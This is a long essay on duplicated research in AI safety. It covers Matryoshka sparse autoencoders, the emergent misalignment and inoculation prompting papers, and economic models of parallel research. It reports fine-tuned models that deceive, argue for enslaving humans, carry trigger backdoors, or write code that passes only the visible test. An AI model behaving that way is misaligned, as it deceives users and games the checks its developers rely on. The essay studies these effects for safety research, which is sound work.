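Nabeshima had asked in the first post whether the terms should have different weights. The joint paper tested weights proportional to the number of latents each size adds, found more absorption, and concluded that equal weights were better. With its five sizes, that scheme would give the smallest dictionary about one-seventeenth of the largest one's weight, a much larger difference than in the weighting that later worked. The two findings are compatible if the best weights lie in between, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

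*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial data with about 16,000 known features. Matryoshka SAEs did unusually well on practical measures despite poor reconstruction, as the 2024 posts had reported for real models.

### How much work was done twice

Both teams thought of applying nested training to SAEs, wrote the code, and ran first experiments to test whether it reduced absorption. The idea was a small extension of published work, and the code for the loss takes less than a page in the joint paper. The duplicated work was roughly one person's on each side, since Nabeshima was the sole author of the first post, and Bussmann wrote his team's code, ran its experiments and drafted its post, with advice from Leask and Nanda.

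A reasonable guess is that the duplicated work took a few weeks of one person's time. If both projects began as attempts to fix absorption, neither likely started before September 2024, which leaves at most about three months. Each team spent much of that time on work the other did not repeat. Nabeshima built the artificial test and a tool for tracing how concepts break up as dictionaries grow, while Bussmann's team ran the SAEBench tests and trained further SAEs to look for shared information between latents.

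The two teams could easily have duplicated more work. The joint paper needed SAEs at several sizes and sparsity levels, comparisons with six other designs, and separate tests of the weighting, the number of nested sizes, and the choice between random and fixed sizes. Two separate conference papers would probably have repeated much of that, but Bussmann commented early enough that the teams had to do it only once.

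## Emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting, 2025 to 2026

In October 2025, two teams that had separately found the same training technique published their papers on the same day and used the same name for it, *inoculation prompting*. Unlike the Matryoshka teams, they decided not to merge because they had learned of each other too late. The technique is partly a remedy for *emergent misalignment*, which researchers had reported that February.

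### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant that writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

The team found this by chance. In an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned habits, they asked a model trained on insecure code whether it was aligned with human values, and its answer was no. Experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. Few people race towards a result they don't expect, but anyone could follow this one up once it was public.

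The paper's controls matter for what came later. Betley and colleagues trained ten models on the insecure code and six on each of three comparison datasets. Models stayed well behaved when they were trained on secure code, on complying with harmful requests, or on insecure code that the user had asked for, supposedly for teaching. The answers in that third dataset were still insecure, and only the request had changed.

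### The follow-ups of June 2025

Several follow-up papers appeared in June, about four months later. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner (not the Alexander Turner of the steering papers), Anna Soligo and others wanted models that showed the effect more cleanly. They used three new sets of training text, one each of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. Their small models gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent before, and coherent answers 99 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent. They found the effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families, and in a model with only half a billion parameters.

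They also produced it with a very small change to a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds a simple correction. In the simplest case, rank 1, the correction consists of two lists of numbers, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$:

$$W'\mathbf{x}=W\mathbf{x}+(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{b}.$$

For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, this means learning 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The correction always pushes the output along the direction $\mathbf{b}$, so it resembles a steering vector whose strength depends on the input $\mathbf{x}$. If one such correction can make a model misbehave broadly, a single direction may account for much of the misalignment.

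The same team tested that idea in a second June paper. They extracted a direction from one misaligned model and removed it from others trained on different data, which reduced the misbehaviour there too. OpenAI researchers reached a similar conclusion with a sparse autoencoder. They compared a model's activations before and after the harmful training and found latents that seemed to stand for misaligned characters, or "personas," one of which had an especially strong effect on the behaviour. (This is the sort of discovery for which Nanda, a co-author of both Turner and Soligo papers, still recommends SAEs.)

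| June 2025 work | What the researchers examined | Relation to the other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Model organisms | New training text and smaller open models | Confirms the original effect |
| Linear directions | A direction shared by several misaligned models | Same team as the row above, and agrees with OpenAI that a simple internal change matters |
| OpenAI's persona features | SAE latents that change during training | Agrees with the row above, but uses another method and describes the change as a persona |
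| Reasoning models | Models that reason at length before answering, trained to misbehave after a trigger | Overlaps in topic only |

The second and third rows are the best example of one group's findings supporting another's, because the groups used different methods and models. The groups in the other rows were less independent. James Chua, Jan Betley, Mia Taylor and Owain Evans wrote the paper on reasoning models. Betley and Evans had also co-written the original paper, and Taylor co-wrote the model organisms paper.

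Not everyone accepts that the misalignment is broad. A reader of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* argued that the models mostly misbehaved when people asked for open-ended advice, a fairly narrow domain, and that the results showed how hard it is for misalignment to spread. The reply was that this depends on what one means by "broad." Later measurements are consistent with both views, since the misalignment spreads beyond the training topic but most answers are still acceptable. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time, respectively, on prompts outside their training topic. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, calls the misalignment "broad (yet uneven)" and reports that a model's activations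 on a question before the harmful training could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting uses the same method as the control with the teaching request. Suppose a training task is to write a function that returns the first element of each sublist, and the only test shown is that `[[1, 2], [3]]` should give `[1, 3]`. A cheating solution is the single line `return [1, 3]`, which passes that test but fails on nearly every other input. A model fine-tuned on many such solutions learns to cheat.

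With inoculation prompting, the researcher keeps the cheating solutions in the training data but adds a sentence to every prompt, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case." The cheating solution then does what the prompt asks. After training, the researcher removes the sentence, and the model is more likely to write a function that works. One researcher summed up the aim as teaching a model "I do X when asked" instead of "I do X."

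Two papers share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) mostly used GPT-4.1, a large commercial model, while Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used small open models. Daniel Tan and Niels Warncke had both been first authors of the emergent misalignment paper, and their team unsurprisingly applied inoculation prompting to emergent misalignment. Wichers worked in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and his co-authors came from the same program, MATS, Anthropic and two other organisations.

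### What Tan's team found

In the simplest test in Tan's paper, GPT-4.1 trained on maths problems with solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish," the model answered in English after training, often still in capitals. When the prompts instead stated that it always capitalises, it wrote Spanish with normal capitalisation after training. Neither combination appeared in the training answers.

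The team then tried to prevent emergent misalignment from three datasets. Two contained insecure code and cheating on tasks, and a new third one contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Surprisingly, training on those harmless preferences also made the model misaligned. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misalignment for all three datasets. The team measured this with eight open questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs per case. The inoculated models still wrote insecure code, cheated on easy tasks and expressed odd tastes, so the instruction had kept these narrow habits from spreading into broader misalignment without removing them.

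Wording made a large difference. A prompt about subtle errors in code worked, but a similar one that didn't mention errors did not. Prompts that mentioned malice worked better than those that mentioned only evil.

Tan and colleagues also tested *backdoors*, hidden behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. They combined 6,000 insecure coding examples that contained a trigger with 6,000 secure ones that didn't. An instruction that the assistant was malicious only when the prompt contained "an unusual token" largely disabled the backdoor, even though it didn't name the trigger. Simply calling the assistant malicious was much less effective.

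A smaller experiment involved *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a preference from data that seem unrelated to that preference. GPT-4.1 initially named the owl as its favourite animal about 10 percent of the time. This rose to 25 percent after it was trained on number lists written by a copy of itself that had been told to love owls. Training instructions that mentioned owls prevented the increase, even one that expressed hatred of them, but an instruction about loving birds did not. The model may have learned that the word "owl" was important more than it learned to like owls.

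The team reported that inoculated models still gave rare misaligned answers and that other prompts could bring the behaviour back. Models trained on the teaching version of the insecure code sometimes became misaligned when told "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity." So at least some of the misalignment had remained in the original control but appeared only in a particular context. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed answers, and not reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and learns from a reward.

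### What Wichers's team found

Wichers's team cared more about whether a model would still learn the useful part of flawed data. They tested four tasks:

| Wanted skill | Unwanted habit in the training data | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving Python problems | Writing code that passes only the visible test | Qwen 2 7B and Mixtral | 0.57 (Mixtral) |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Giving higher ratings whenever a review mentions ambiance | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |
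| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with the user, right or wrong | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
| Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Insulting people | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |

To learn how to choose an instruction, the team measured how strongly each candidate brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, then how well it protected the model when they used it in training. The last column gives the correlation between the two measurements. The higher it is, the better the first predicted the second.

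Inoculation reduced the unwanted habit in all four tasks, usually with little loss of the skill. With two of the four instructions for the Python task, Qwen solved more problems after training than before, although every solution it had trained on was a cheat. It could apparently still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from those solutions. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C#, worked much less well. The team also tested a simpler remedy, leaving the training prompts unchanged and asking for good behaviour after training. In the Python task, every inoculation prompt worked better than this remedy.

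Inoculation prompting could be fragile. Telling Gemma to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct helped, but "respond as if" was far less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly left the model agreeing with wrong answers. Longer training weakened the effect in two of the tasks. Two of the six models tested became more willing to show the unwanted behaviour when asked to, and one of them, Qwen 2.5, also became more willing to follow harmful requests in general. Researchers also have to know which behaviour they want to prevent before they can ask for it.

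### Why it might work

Both teams proposed roughly the same explanation. If the instruction already makes the model misbehave, it has little left to learn from misbehaving examples. Wichers and colleagues expressed this as a formula, which with simpler symbols is

$$a=b+k(d-e).$$

Here $b$ and $a$ measure how strongly the model shows a trait unprompted, before and after training. The training answers show the trait at level $d$. Before training, the model shows it at level $e$ when given the instruction. Training with the instruction therefore changes the trait by $d-e$, and $k$ is the fraction of that change that carries over to ordinary prompts.

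Suppose cheating starts at 5 on a scale of 100, the training answers are at 100, and $k$ is 0.9.

| Level of cheating that the instruction brings out before training ($e$) | Cheating after training, without the instruction ($a$) |
|---|---|
| 40 | 59 |
| 70 | 32 |
| 95 | 9.5 |

The same formula applies to the wanted skill. If the skill starts at 40, the training data are at 70 and the instruction doesn't affect it, training raises it to 67. But if the instruction alone raises it to 70, the model has nothing to learn from the data, and the skill stays at 40 without the instruction. Wichers's team saw something similar when they trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful. Asking for playfulness during training stopped the model from learning playfulness, as intended, but also from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic. With answers that were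 playful and brief, they could block brevity and keep nearly all the playfulness.

Across 32 combinations of traits and instructions in this artificial test, $k$ was consistently close to 1, though smaller for large changes. The formula fits the Python task less well. None of the instructions made Qwen 2 cheat before training, so $e$ was no higher than $b$ and the instructions should have given almost no protection, but they still worked. Qwen 2 had no prior training in following instructions. One guess is that it learned to follow them early in the fine-tuning, after which the explanation would apply.

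In the comments on the joint announcement, a member of Wichers's project said they had first hoped that asking for the cheating would keep the model obedient, since it would be doing what it was told. They now thought that it mainly stopped training from strengthening a cheating persona. If the first theory were right, a developer could use one general instruction throughout training, telling the model to get reward by any means. The team found that such general instructions worked less well than specific ones, which is a problem for developers who can't predict how a model will cheat.

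### Two papers, one name and one date

*Inoculation prompting*, the joint post announcing both papers, explains the arrangement in a footnote. The groups learned of each other's work too late for merging to make sense to them, but they still saw value in a common name and a coordinated release. Wichers's group adopted the name that Tan's group had proposed. The post's author thanked everyone for caring more about "object-level impact than personal accreditation," which had made the coordination go smoothly.

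This account comes from the participants, who shared credit and so have some reason to describe it warmly, but the papers are consistent with it. Wichers's team thanks Tan for the name, Tan's team thanks Samuel Marks, the last author of the Wichers paper, for his feedback, and each team describes the other's paper as concurrent work.

Each team gave up the chance to be first. Wichers's team also gave up naming its own technique, which has some value because people tend to remember whoever named a thing. Tan's team kept its name but had to share it, so a reader who searches for "inoculation prompting" finds two papers with nearly the same title, in which each team says it introduces or proposes the method. In return, neither team risked coming second. A team that trusts such an agreement can finish its experiments without worrying that a rival's preprint will appear first. Papers released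 on the same day also count as concurrent under every conference's rules.

Neither team could have claimed the whole idea anyway. Tan's team points out that the teaching control of February 2025 was already a form of inoculation. Over the summer, Runjin Chen and others at Anthropic and elsewhere had described *preventative steering*, which pushes a model towards an unwanted trait during training with a steering vector instead of a sentence. Henry Sleight, a co-author of that work, also worked on the Wichers paper.

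Ariana Azarbal and others described a third piece of concurrent work, which they called recontextualization, in a forum post on 14 October. They applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning, the case that both papers had left open. The model writes an answer under one prompt and then learns from it as if it had received another. According to Wichers and colleagues, this can reduce *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend. The work should not be counted as a third independent discovery, because Azarbal and her co-author Victor Gillioz also co-wrote the Wichers paper, and Wichers co-wrote theirs.

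### A disagreement in the comments

Merging would probably have saved little work, because the experiments barely overlapped. But a joint paper might have resolved a disagreement that emerged only after publication. A member of Tan's team wrote that an instruction has to be true of all the data. In the backdoor test, "malicious" described only half of the examples and gave much less protection. Wichers replied that he had found something different and suggested follow-up experiments. He had mixed cheating and correct Python solutions in equal parts and put a request to cheat before each one, and the resulting model coded better than the original.

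The two results may not conflict. In Tan's data a trigger marked every bad example, so the model could learn a simple rule linking the trigger to the behaviour, and a general remark about malice would not account for that rule. Wichers's cheating examples had no such trigger. The models and measures also differed. One team would need to run both tests on the same model to find out whether the results conflict.

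Readers also worried that training a model to ignore some instructions might make it worse at following instructions in general. Wichers ran a standard test of instruction-following on models he had inoculated with clean data, where the instruction asks for bad behaviour but the answers are good. Performance got worse for the Reddit task but not for the Python task, and he added the result to the paper. A referee might have asked for the same test, but months later.

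### Tying a habit to a prompt

A more serious criticism came from researchers who re-ran seven set-ups based on the two papers. Both teams had trained with a fixed sentence in the prompt and tested without it. A model can associate what it learns with any fixed text present during training, and then show less of it when the text is missing. The critics call this *conditionalization*. It affects wanted and unwanted traits alike, even if the sentence describes neither. If it explains the results, an inoculation prompt could seem to work only because the test prompt differs from the training prompt.

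Tan's own data contain a hint of this. A Qwen model trained with the Spanish instruction answered in English capitals 35 percent of the time when the test prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." Adding "Be concise" to that prompt raised the figure to 75 percent. The added words had nothing to do with language or capitals, yet they greatly changed how well the method appeared to work.

The critics compared inoculation prompts with irrelevant ones, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. They also tried thousands of rephrasings of each inoculation prompt, so that the model could not rely on a fixed wording. The table shows how strong they judged the evidence to be in each set-up.

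| Set-up | Source | Irrelevant prompts suppress some traits | Inoculation also suppresses the wanted trait | Rephrasing restores the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of writing styles | Wichers | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Python problems | Wichers | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Reddit replies | Wichers | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |
| Spanish and capitals | Tan | No, the opposite | Strong | Strong |
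| Bad medical advice | Similar to Tan | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Tan | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Cheating on tasks | Tan | Moderate | Strong | Strong |

In the three emergent misalignment set-ups (the last three rows), the "wanted" trait is the narrow habit itself, such as giving bad medical advice.

For writing styles, rephrasing recovered most of the wanted style and only slightly increased the unwanted one. In the emergent misalignment experiments, rephrasing eliminated the reduction in misalignment with insecure code and removed most of it with cheating on tasks. Merely training with one neutral system prompt and testing with another also reduced misalignment noticeably. But the critics acknowledge that rephrasing may interfere with real inoculation too, so these experiments don't show how much of the original effect was spurious.

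They raised a second problem, which the formula above implies. Sometimes the instruction describes exactly what the training data contain, as when a model is told to write insecure code and every answer in the data is insecure code. The model can then produce such answers from the start, so it learns hardly anything from the training, good or bad, and avoids misalignment much as it would if it hadn't been trained on the data at all.

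Some of the original evidence still holds. Both teams had found that irrelevant or placebo instructions did much worse than relevant ones, which conditionalization alone can't explain. Wichers's team had also measured the wanted skills without the instruction and found that the models had largely learned them. The critics themselves conclude that when inoculation works well, it mainly involves a real effect on the unwanted trait. They also used weaker models and one training run per data point, and could not reproduce some of the starting conditions. For example, their untrained model scored about 0.32 for persuasion on the Reddit task, compared with their estimate of about 0.08 for the original.

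Inoculation may work by tying the habit to the prompt. Tan's team had suggested that a model might learn to show the trait only in a certain context. The dispute is mostly about whether the instruction ties only the bad trait to the prompt, or everything the model learns. Both teams changed the prompt between training and testing, so their agreement does not show how much that change contributed.

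### Findings of 2026

Newer experiments suggest that the effect is real. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* covers three 6.9-billion-parameter models, two of which had earlier been trained to behave better. Strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3 percent to 0.2–0.3 percent, and instructions that brought out the trait worked better than placebos. Some protection remained even when the instruction was still in the prompt at test time. If the models had only tied their misbehaviour to the instruction, it should have returned in full.

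The Center on Long-Term Risk, where Tan and most of his co-authors did their work, has taken the criticism seriously. Its follow-up, *Don't Inoculate Everything*, attributes two failures to giving every training example the same instruction. Prompts that only resemble the instruction can bring back the unwanted trait, acting as a kind of accidental backdoor, and the wanted trait can become tied to the instruction because the model never sees one without the other. Tan's team has also softened the claim in its paper's title. In October 2025, the team wrote that eliciting traits in training "can suppress them" later, and in the ICLR version it writes that this "can reduce trait expression."

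In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (ICLR 2026), Soligo and Turner's team studied why models tend to learn general misbehaviour when narrow misbehaviour would also fit the data. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering vectors, like fine-tuning, can cause emergent misalignment.

Other researchers have tried to improve on the sentence in the prompt. Posts that link to the joint announcement include one in July 2026 on "inoculation adapters" and two in September on midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training and its fine-tuning. One of the September posts describes using invented words for inoculation, and the other reports that midtraining does not prevent emergent misalignment from reward hacking. The two September posts went up two minutes apart, so either one team wrote both or two teams again coordinated their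 timing.

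## When parallel work is replication and when it is wasted effort

When two teams reach the same result independently, each has to think of the method, write the code and pay for the computing, which takes months they could have spent on problems nobody was working on. But the second team has also checked the first team's result, probably without meaning to, and few funders or conferences would have supported that check. Economists and philosophers of science have thought much more about the waste than about the checking.

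### How many teams one problem needs

Dasgupta and Maskin write in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) that "parallelism need not imply waste." Nobody knows in advance which projects will succeed, so an important problem often deserves more than one team.

A second team working on the same problem insures against the first one failing. Suppose, for illustration, that each team independently has a 0.3 chance of solving the problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so the second team adds 0.21. On an easy problem, where each team has a 0.9 chance, the second team adds only 0.09.

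Whether 0.21 is worth a team's time depends on what else the team could do. Suppose a team would have a 0.16 chance of solving any one of several neglected problems, all equally valuable. Suppose also that every team on the popular problem is equally likely to get the credit for solving it.

| Teams on the popular problem | Chance that at least one succeeds | Added by the latest team | Each team's chance of the credit |
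|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

A third team would add 0.15 solutions on average to the popular problem and 0.16 to a neglected one, so the field should stop at two teams on the popular problem. More teams will join, because each considers only its own chance of the credit. The fifth team still has a 0.17 chance, so it joins too, but a sixth would do better on a neglected problem. Five teams on the popular problem produce 0.83 solutions on average, while two teams there and three on separate neglected problems would produce 0.99, about a fifth more. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's (2021) model, competing firms similarly put too many resources into the areas with the highest returns and tackle good problems too soon.

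The insurance is also worth less if the teams tend to fail together, as they will if they use the same method. Dasgupta and Maskin studied how similar two competitors would make their projects. In their model, each team chooses a point on a line, $a_1$ or $a_2$. The closer the points, the more closely the two outcomes are linked, and an unusual project near either end costs more than one in the middle. If the results have values $x_1$ and $x_2$, society benefits only from the better one, so it wants the teams to maximise

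$$\mathbb{E}[\max(x_1,x_2)]-C(a_1)-C(a_2),$$

where $C$ is the cost of a project. But the better result also takes the whole reward, so the first team maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[x_1\ \text{if}\ x_1>x_2,\ \text{otherwise}\ 0]-C(a_1).$$

Dasgupta and Maskin prove that, under some symmetry conditions, two competing teams choose projects that are too similar. If a team chooses a project less like its rival's, the rival is more likely to succeed when the team fails. Society benefits from this, but the team gets no reward for it.

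In a simpler case, suppose two teams use the usual method, which has a 0.4 chance of working and works either for both or for neither. If both teams succeed, they split the credit equally, so each expects 0.20. An unusual method has an independent 0.2 chance of working. If one team switched to it, the chance that somebody solves the problem would rise from 0.40 to 0.52. But neither team switches, because doing so would lower its own expected credit to 0.16 and raise its rival's to 0.36.

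Sharing the credit does not necessarily solve this. Dasgupta and Maskin find that projects are still too similar in a version of their model where each project either succeeds or fails and two successful teams each keep part of the reward. They call their conclusion tentative, however, and other models give different results. *The road not taken*, a later article, finds that more intense competition among firms leads to more varied projects and less duplication.

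### How a prize can spread researchers out

The wish for credit can also draw people away from a crowded method. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. X-ray crystallography is more likely to reveal it than guessing with toy models, so the chemists, being rational, all use crystallography. But only guessing would work for this molecule, so none of them finds its structure.

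In a neighbouring country, the chemists are ruthless egoists who want the prize for solving the molecule. When X-ray laboratories are full of competitors, a selfish chemist may have a better chance of winning with a less promising method that few others use. In one of Kitcher's versions, a method with $n$ people succeeds with probability

$$p\,(1-e^{-kn}),$$

where $p$ is the most that any number of people could achieve with that method and $k$ is how quickly extra people help. He assumes that at most one of the methods will work. For 20 chemists, with $k$ = 0.3 and a $p$ of 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for toy models (my own choice of numbers would do as well as any other, so these are only an illustration), the results are as follows.

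| How the chemists choose | Using X-rays | Using toy models | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the better method | 20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Everyone chases the prize | 13 | 7 | 0.75 |
| The best possible division | 11 | 9 | 0.76 |

The egoists do almost as well as a perfect planner. But Kitcher also considers methods that make little progress until several people work on them. With his formula for that case and the same numbers, each of 20 chemists using X-rays has a 0.025 chance of the prize. One who left to work alone with toy models would have a 0.022 chance, so nobody leaves, although two who left together would each have a 0.039 chance. Kitcher therefore sees some use in laboratory directors who can take their students with them when they switch methods. In AI safety, supervisors who choose projects for several newcomers at once could play the same role, if they don't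 all choose the popular method.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens explains the priority rule's harshness towards teams that come a close second as a way of distributing researchers among projects. He argues that the rule works well where a second success adds little to the first.

Credit can spread researchers across projects only if they know what others are working on. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easy project and a harder one with the same payoff. Each scientist's expected reward depended on how much they would add to a project's chance of success, and each could see only the choices of scientists within a certain distance. When they could see just over a third of the others, most chose the easy project, a severe misallocation.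 When they could see fewer than about one in eight, nobody chose the harder project. A scientist who sees few colleagues behaves as if the community were small, and a small community does best to concentrate on the easy project.

AI safety researchers are often in this position because companies don't announce most of their unfinished work. The two inoculation prompting teams, for example, learned of each other too late to merge. Strevens examines other ways the priority rule can fail in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013). In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider object that such models leave out important aspects of how scientists assign credit. For example, a famous laboratory that comes second may still get most of the citations, so it has less reason to avoid a crowded problem.

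For AI safety, a more basic limitation is that these models barely account for published results that are wrong. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. Dasgupta and Maskin say that repeating a discovery adds no value, but in a footnote they set aside independent confirmation as "a different matter altogether." Interpretability has no quality score that could settle whether a result is right, so a second team's success in finding the same result may be quite valuable.

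### What a second positive result is worth

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. A study of it gives a positive result 80 percent of the time if it is true and 20 percent of the time if it is false. After one positive result, the probability that the claim is true is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.80.$$

If a second, independent study is also positive, the probability rises to 0.94:

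$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2}=\frac{0.64}{0.68}\approx0.94.$$

Now suppose that half of all false positives come from a flaw that both studies share. When the first study is wrong because of that flaw, the second is certain to be wrong too. Otherwise the second has its usual 20 percent chance of a false positive. The probability that both studies support a false claim is then 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12, instead of 0.04, and two positive results give only

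$$\frac{0.64}{0.64+0.12}\approx0.84.$$

The second study has raised the probability by 4 percentage points instead of 14. A third study with the same flaw would not help. Three independent positive results would give 0.98, but three that share the flaw give 0.83, slightly less than two. (Studies of a true effect sometimes miss it, whereas the flaw never fails to produce a positive result, so a perfect record is a little suspicious.)

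The value of a check also depends on how many people plan to build on the result. Suppose they would cancel their projects if a second study were negative, and that the projects are worthless if the claim is false. After one positive study, the claim has a 0.2 chance of being false. An independent check would catch the error 80 percent of the time, which saves 0.16 of a project on average for each one planned. A check that shares the first study's flaw would catch it only 40 percent of the time and save 0.08. If a check takes as much work as one project, it saves more work than it takes when at least 7 projects depend on the claim, or 13 if it shares the flaw. Both thresholds should be higher, because a check can also wrongly stop work on a true claim.

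By this measure, the second SAE paper of 2023 was probably worth the effort even if it shared several flaws with the first, since far more than 13 projects followed. Most results attract much less follow-up work, so duplicating them is harder to defend.

### Judging whether two papers are independent

In practice, no one knows how large a flaw two agreeing teams share, but readers can ask what the teams had in common. Each difference between the teams makes a particular kind of mistake less likely to explain their agreement.

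| What the teams did separately | What is less likely to explain the agreement |
|---|---|
| Wrote their own code | A programming error |
| Studied different language models | A quirk of one model |
| Used different data | A pattern peculiar to one dataset |
| Chose different metrics | A score that rewards the wrong thing |
| Made different assumptions | A mistaken idea of how models work |

Competing teams usually write their own code and often study different language models. The pairs of 2023 to 2025 generally did both, but their metrics and assumptions were less independent. In 2024, three companies compared SAE designs on the same two scores and mostly left open whether better scores made an SAE more useful. Both Matryoshka teams assumed that a small dictionary would learn general concepts cleanly, and both inoculation teams changed the prompt between training and testing.

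This is to be expected from accidental pairs, because a shared assumption is often why two teams had the same idea at the same time. People who deliberately looked for weaknesses did better. A commenter used a toy model to expose the Matryoshka assumption, and critics who re-ran the inoculation experiments questioned the change of prompt.

How strongly two positive papers support a claim also depends on whether either team would have published a negative result. In the example above, two teams testing a false claim have a 4 percent chance of both getting a positive result. If five teams test it, the chance that at least two get a positive result is 26 percent. A reader who sees two positive papers and doesn't know about the other three teams will be far too confident in the claim.

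AI safety researchers publish some disappointing results, as Google DeepMind did with its tests of SAEs. But this is easy for a well-known team with its own website. A student whose steering vector does nothing has less reason to write up the result, particularly if the student suspects a bug.

It also matters whether either team changed course after learning of the other's work. Just knowing that someone else has succeeded can change what people do. Dasgupta and Maskin quote a history of the transistor estimating that perhaps twenty-five organisations could have made one once they knew it was possible. A team that knows a result exists may keep adjusting its experiment until the result appears, and then stop.

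Hill and Stein found measurable signs of such influence in structural biology. Teams scooped before depositing their structures were more likely to use a technique that starts from a known, similar structure, such as the one the winner had just published. This was sensible, but it made their structures weaker as independent checks. Their shift towards writing about what the protein does also reduced both the waste and the replication.

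There is good evidence that Bart Bussmann reached his Matryoshka results independently, because he could already describe a main finding in his first comment on the rival post. The two SAE teams of 2023 had read each other's drafts, so readers can't be as sure which choices each team would have made alone.

### Projects that leave no paper

Pairs of published papers are a biased sample of duplicated work, because a pair becomes visible only if both teams succeed. If each team has a 30 percent chance of success, a pair appears at most 9 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent if each has a 90 percent chance. Visible pairs therefore come disproportionately from easy problems, where a second team adds little to the chance that at least one succeeds. Dasgupta and Maskin similarly warn that the recorded cases understate how much effort scientists duplicate.

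Other projects disappear because a team gives up after being scooped. Only 6 percent of the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey said they would abandon a manuscript they had just completed. Giving up is presumably more tempting halfway through, but the PDB doesn't record those cases. AI safety has no comparable archive even for finished work. When a team stops halfway through its experiments, a partial replication of the published result is lost. A short post with the results so far would preserve much of the value, but it would earn little credit.

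Some researchers never start work in an area because they expect it to become crowded. Erik Jenner, a PhD student in AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, listed this among the research mistakes he had made over two years. He soon became convinced of the value of AI control, the attempt to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are not aligned with what people want. But he assumed that everyone else would be convinced too and that the area would fill up, so he continued with other work. In hindsight this seemed "really silly" to him, and he suspected he had been looking for a reason not to change his research.

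Jenner may have been right to expect a crowd, since he elsewhere names control among several directions that had captured a lot of excitement. But a popular area can still need more people, and if everybody stays away because they expect a crowd, there won't be one. Jenner also came to think that control work calls for particular tastes, such as a liking for pessimistic assumptions and adversarial tests. Many people who agreed that it was important might therefore never have joined.

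He had the opposite complaint about sparse autoencoders. He wrote that investing heavily in them might have made sense for Anthropic if nobody else had done so, but Anthropic's example led many others to work on them too. He thought people paid more attention to Anthropic's research than to most other work, and also chose topics that might get them hired at a large company. If he is right, smaller rewards for being first would not necessarily mean fewer people working on the same topic, because many chose it for other reasons.

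### Remedies that people have tried

In 2018, the journal PLOS Biology announced that it would consider papers that confirm or extend a recently published study. Its editors wrote that "summiting Everest second is still an incredible achievement." The journal values the second paper partly because it agrees with the first. Conference rules on concurrent work also protect the second team, but mostly by having reviewers disregard the rival paper.

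Hill and Stein discuss the policy but don't measure its effects. They do find that papers released within a month of the winner's had no citation penalty, while those released eight months later received about 50 percent fewer citations. Some of the slower papers may have been weaker already, which could explain part of the difference. But a short grace period could make the second team hurry, much as a conference deadline does.

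One publisher would share its data with Hill and Stein only anonymously, because it didn't want public evidence that it accepted scooped papers. A second team has trouble proving that it would have finished without the first paper's help, which is one explanation economists give for why it gets so little credit.

Announcing a project early could provide that proof, if the announcement is dated and detailed. Muldoon and Weisberg's simulation suggests that early announcements might also help researchers avoid overcrowded problems. AI researchers have made little use of formal announcements. According to *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, workshops on preregistration at two large conferences, in 2019 and 2021, had apparently not changed anyone's practice by 2023. The version of preregistration the paper discusses has another advantage for replication, since reviewers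 judge the plan before anyone knows the results, and a negative result should therefore have as good a chance of publication as a positive one.

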